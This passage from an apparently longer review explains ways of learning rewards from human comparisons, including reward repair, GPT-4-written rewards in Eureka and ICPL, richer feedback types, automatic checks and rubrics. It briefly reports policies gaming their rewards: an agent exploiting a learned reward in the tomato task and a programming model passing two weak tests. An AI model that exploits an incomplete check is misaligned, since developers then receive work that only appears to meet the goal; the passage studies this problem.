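| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment above health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 |

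After two rounds (722 to 12,482 comparisons), the repaired rewards produced better policies than every rival method on three tasks. On the traffic task, they only matched learning from scratch. No rival produced a better policy on any task within the budgets tested. Learning from scratch was also unstable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward function rewarded standing on a tomato's square, so the agent stayed with one tomato instead of watering them all.

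Starting from a formula was not enough. The residual reward method of Cao and colleagues also learns a correction, but it compares runs of the current policy with each other. In the tomato task, all of these runs headed for the sprinkler, and the judge preferred the ones that happened to pass more tomatoes on the way. The program learned to value that route more and never explored the rest of the grid. Comparisons with a reference policy avoided this problem, even when the reference policy acted at random.

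The method also needed more comparisons when the formula penalised some good behaviour. In the insulin task, the policy got worse after training on the repaired reward for much longer than it had during the repair.

A simulated teacher answered every question. People would take longer, because they would have to compare complete runs, such as whole histories of lockdowns. At a minute each, 6,241 comparisons would take 104 hours. People might need to make fewer, because those comparisons pair up only 158 runs, and about 930 correct answers could rank them all.

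### Letting a language model write the formula

Eureka automated the trial and error of reward design. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each, picked the reward function whose policy had the best task score, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how each term in that function had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions. Eureka did five separate runs of five rounds each, producing 400 reward functions per task.

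Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Each task already had a score that measured success, for example by checking whether an object had reached the right position. Eureka can therefore turn a known goal into a reward that is easy to learn from, but it can't discover what the goal should be.

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the task score with human choices. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward functions, and a person watches videos of the six resulting policies and picks the best and the worst. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best policy and four to find the worst of the remaining five. The five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

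Yu and colleagues report that this reduces the number of comparisons at least 30-fold. The table gives scores on the five tasks that they also tested with people. Higher is better:

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, simulated teacher | ICPL, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
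| Shadow Hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

Most of ICPL's advantage over PEBBLE came before any human feedback. GPT-4's initial rewards outperformed PEBBLE with 15,000 comparisons on all five tasks, because the model had the task description and the simulator's code. Human choices improved the scores further, but on every task the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation of the results without feedback. Each score is also the best of five experiments, with up to 30 policies in each, which favours ICPL. So the 30-fold figure is mainly evidence that a written description can replace thousands of comparisons when the task is easy to describe.

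Human choices mattered more in making a humanoid "jump like a real human", a task with no formula for the reward. The robot usually jumped oddly, lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Scoring attempts by height off the ground would have rejected the first-round choice that led to this jump. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback, though they judged only one pair of videos.

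Each round requires training six policies, so people wait several hours between choices. They must also be able to judge the videos. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether the dog was obeying.

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but *MAPL* (2026) notes that the rewards they write for legged robots still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning. It instead has a language model compare pairs of runs on several objectives, and builds the reward from those comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) combines generated rewards with preferences from AI models, and acknowledges that errors in either can carry over into the policy. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AI feedback is easier to scale than human feedback but weakens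 alignment with people.

### More information per question

A person who has watched two clips often knows more than which one is better. Ranking several options is the simplest way to collect some of that knowledge. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, the program learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. This is consistent with how much information each answer can provide. Three options have six possible rankings, so a ranking provides at most 2.6 bits, while a choice among five provides at most 2.3. Ranking three options also requires the person to watch two fewer clips.

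A slider lets people show how much better one option is. With five positions it can provide up to 2.3 bits, but only if people use it consistently. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Comparative language, such as "stay further from the vase", identifies what should change and in which direction, which can provide up to four bits if there are eight features and two directions. But the program has to connect the words to the right feature, and the sentence doesn't specify how much further. *Masked IRL* (2025) also uses language, but to resolve what a demonstration leaves ambiguous.

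People can also explain their choices. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, first train a simulator on recordings of a driving game. A person plays in this simulator for a few minutes and can crash without doing any damage. The person then compares clips from those runs and gives a reason for each choice, which changes the label that the reward model learns from:

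- If the first clip is better because the second is unsafe, the label is 1.
- If the first clip is better for an ordinary reason, the label can be 0.75.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in return of ln 3, or about 1.1. A label of 1 corresponds to no finite difference, so training keeps widening the gap between the two returns. The agent therefore loses much more reward for driving into another car than for taking a corner slowly. In tests with real users, the reasons made the agent safer in the respects people had named, but sometimes made it slower or less safe in other respects.

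If a comparison takes four seconds and explaining it takes another 16, each explained comparison has to be as useful as five plain ones. This seems plausible when the reward model has learned the wrong feature, as it did with the coloured cubes in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. But a program wrote the reasons in that experiment, so it doesn't show how long people would take to explain their choices.

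Recording response time requires no extra effort from the judge. People tend to answer quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close, so the delay indicates the size of the gap. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a new person's reward from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not enough for this and that adding response times makes the reward identifiable. However, a delay caused by an interruption could still be mistaken for indecision.

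### Automatic checks for language models

For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid learning a reward. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, runs the code against tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. The reward is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. Like a comparison, each check provides at most one bit, but a computer can run millions of them, which is why automatic checks now provide much of the training signal for reasoning.

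*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential way to combine preference comparisons with other rewards. DeepSeek trained its model's reasoning with rule-based rewards, which came from checking answers and running code. It avoided neural reward models at that stage because the policy might learn to exploit them. Later, it used reward models trained on preferences to make the model helpful and harmless.

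A policy can also exploit an incomplete check, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did with its two simple tests. A fuller set of tests helps but takes work to write.

Many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the requests from InstructGPT's customers. No test can establish whether a summary kept the right points, whether advice suits the person asking, or whether a story is good. Code can pass every test and still be hard to understand.

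### Rubrics for everything else

For such requests, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of what a good reply should contain. An AI judge checks the reply against each item, and a program adds up the points. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for recommending an unnecessary drug. A reply that advises emergency care but also recommends the drug earns 2 of a possible 15 points, a score of 0.13.

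OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) applies this method to 5,000 medical conversations, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of score can serve as a reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions. These policies did better than ones trained on a single overall grade from an AI judge for each reply. Rubrics can also produce comparisons, as the four criteria did in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments.

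A rubric is a hand-written reward in English, so it has the same weaknesses as other hand-written rewards. Its author has to choose the items, and the policy gets no reward for anything missing from the list. For example, a reply could satisfy every item in a rubric about chest pain and still be too long for a frightened person to read.

Comparisons could help with both problems. If a rubric has ten items, comparisons only need to set ten weights, which might take no more than a few hundred answers. When people consistently prefer the reply with the lower score, the rubric is probably missing something. Using comparisons to find and fix such gaps would apply reward repair to language, with the rubric as the formula being repaired.

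### What still needs a judge

All of these methods still need somebody to judge outcomes. A person chose Eureka's task scores, programmers write the tests, doctors write the rubrics, and reward repair finds a fault only if the judge can recognise bad behaviour. If a log doesn't show an error message, a person using that log to repair a formula will miss the error, just as someone comparing logs would.

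Combining comparisons with other sources of reward changes what people have to judge and how often. A programmer who writes a good test makes one judgment, which the test then applies to millions of answers, along with any mistake in it. Random mistakes in separate comparisons partly cancel out, whereas an error that no test covers goes uncaught in every answer. Rules written in advance therefore suit the parts of a task that people can state precisely and check, and comparisons suit the parts that people recognise only when they see them.

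Comparisons alone are still the best choice when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, describe it well enough for a language model, or write a formula that is even roughly right, and when people can judge the results quickly. They can also take the least effort for a single small task, as they did for OpenAI's backflip. For a task that needs 15,000 comparisons, or one where a formula already gets most cases right, teaching everything through comparisons would be wasteful.
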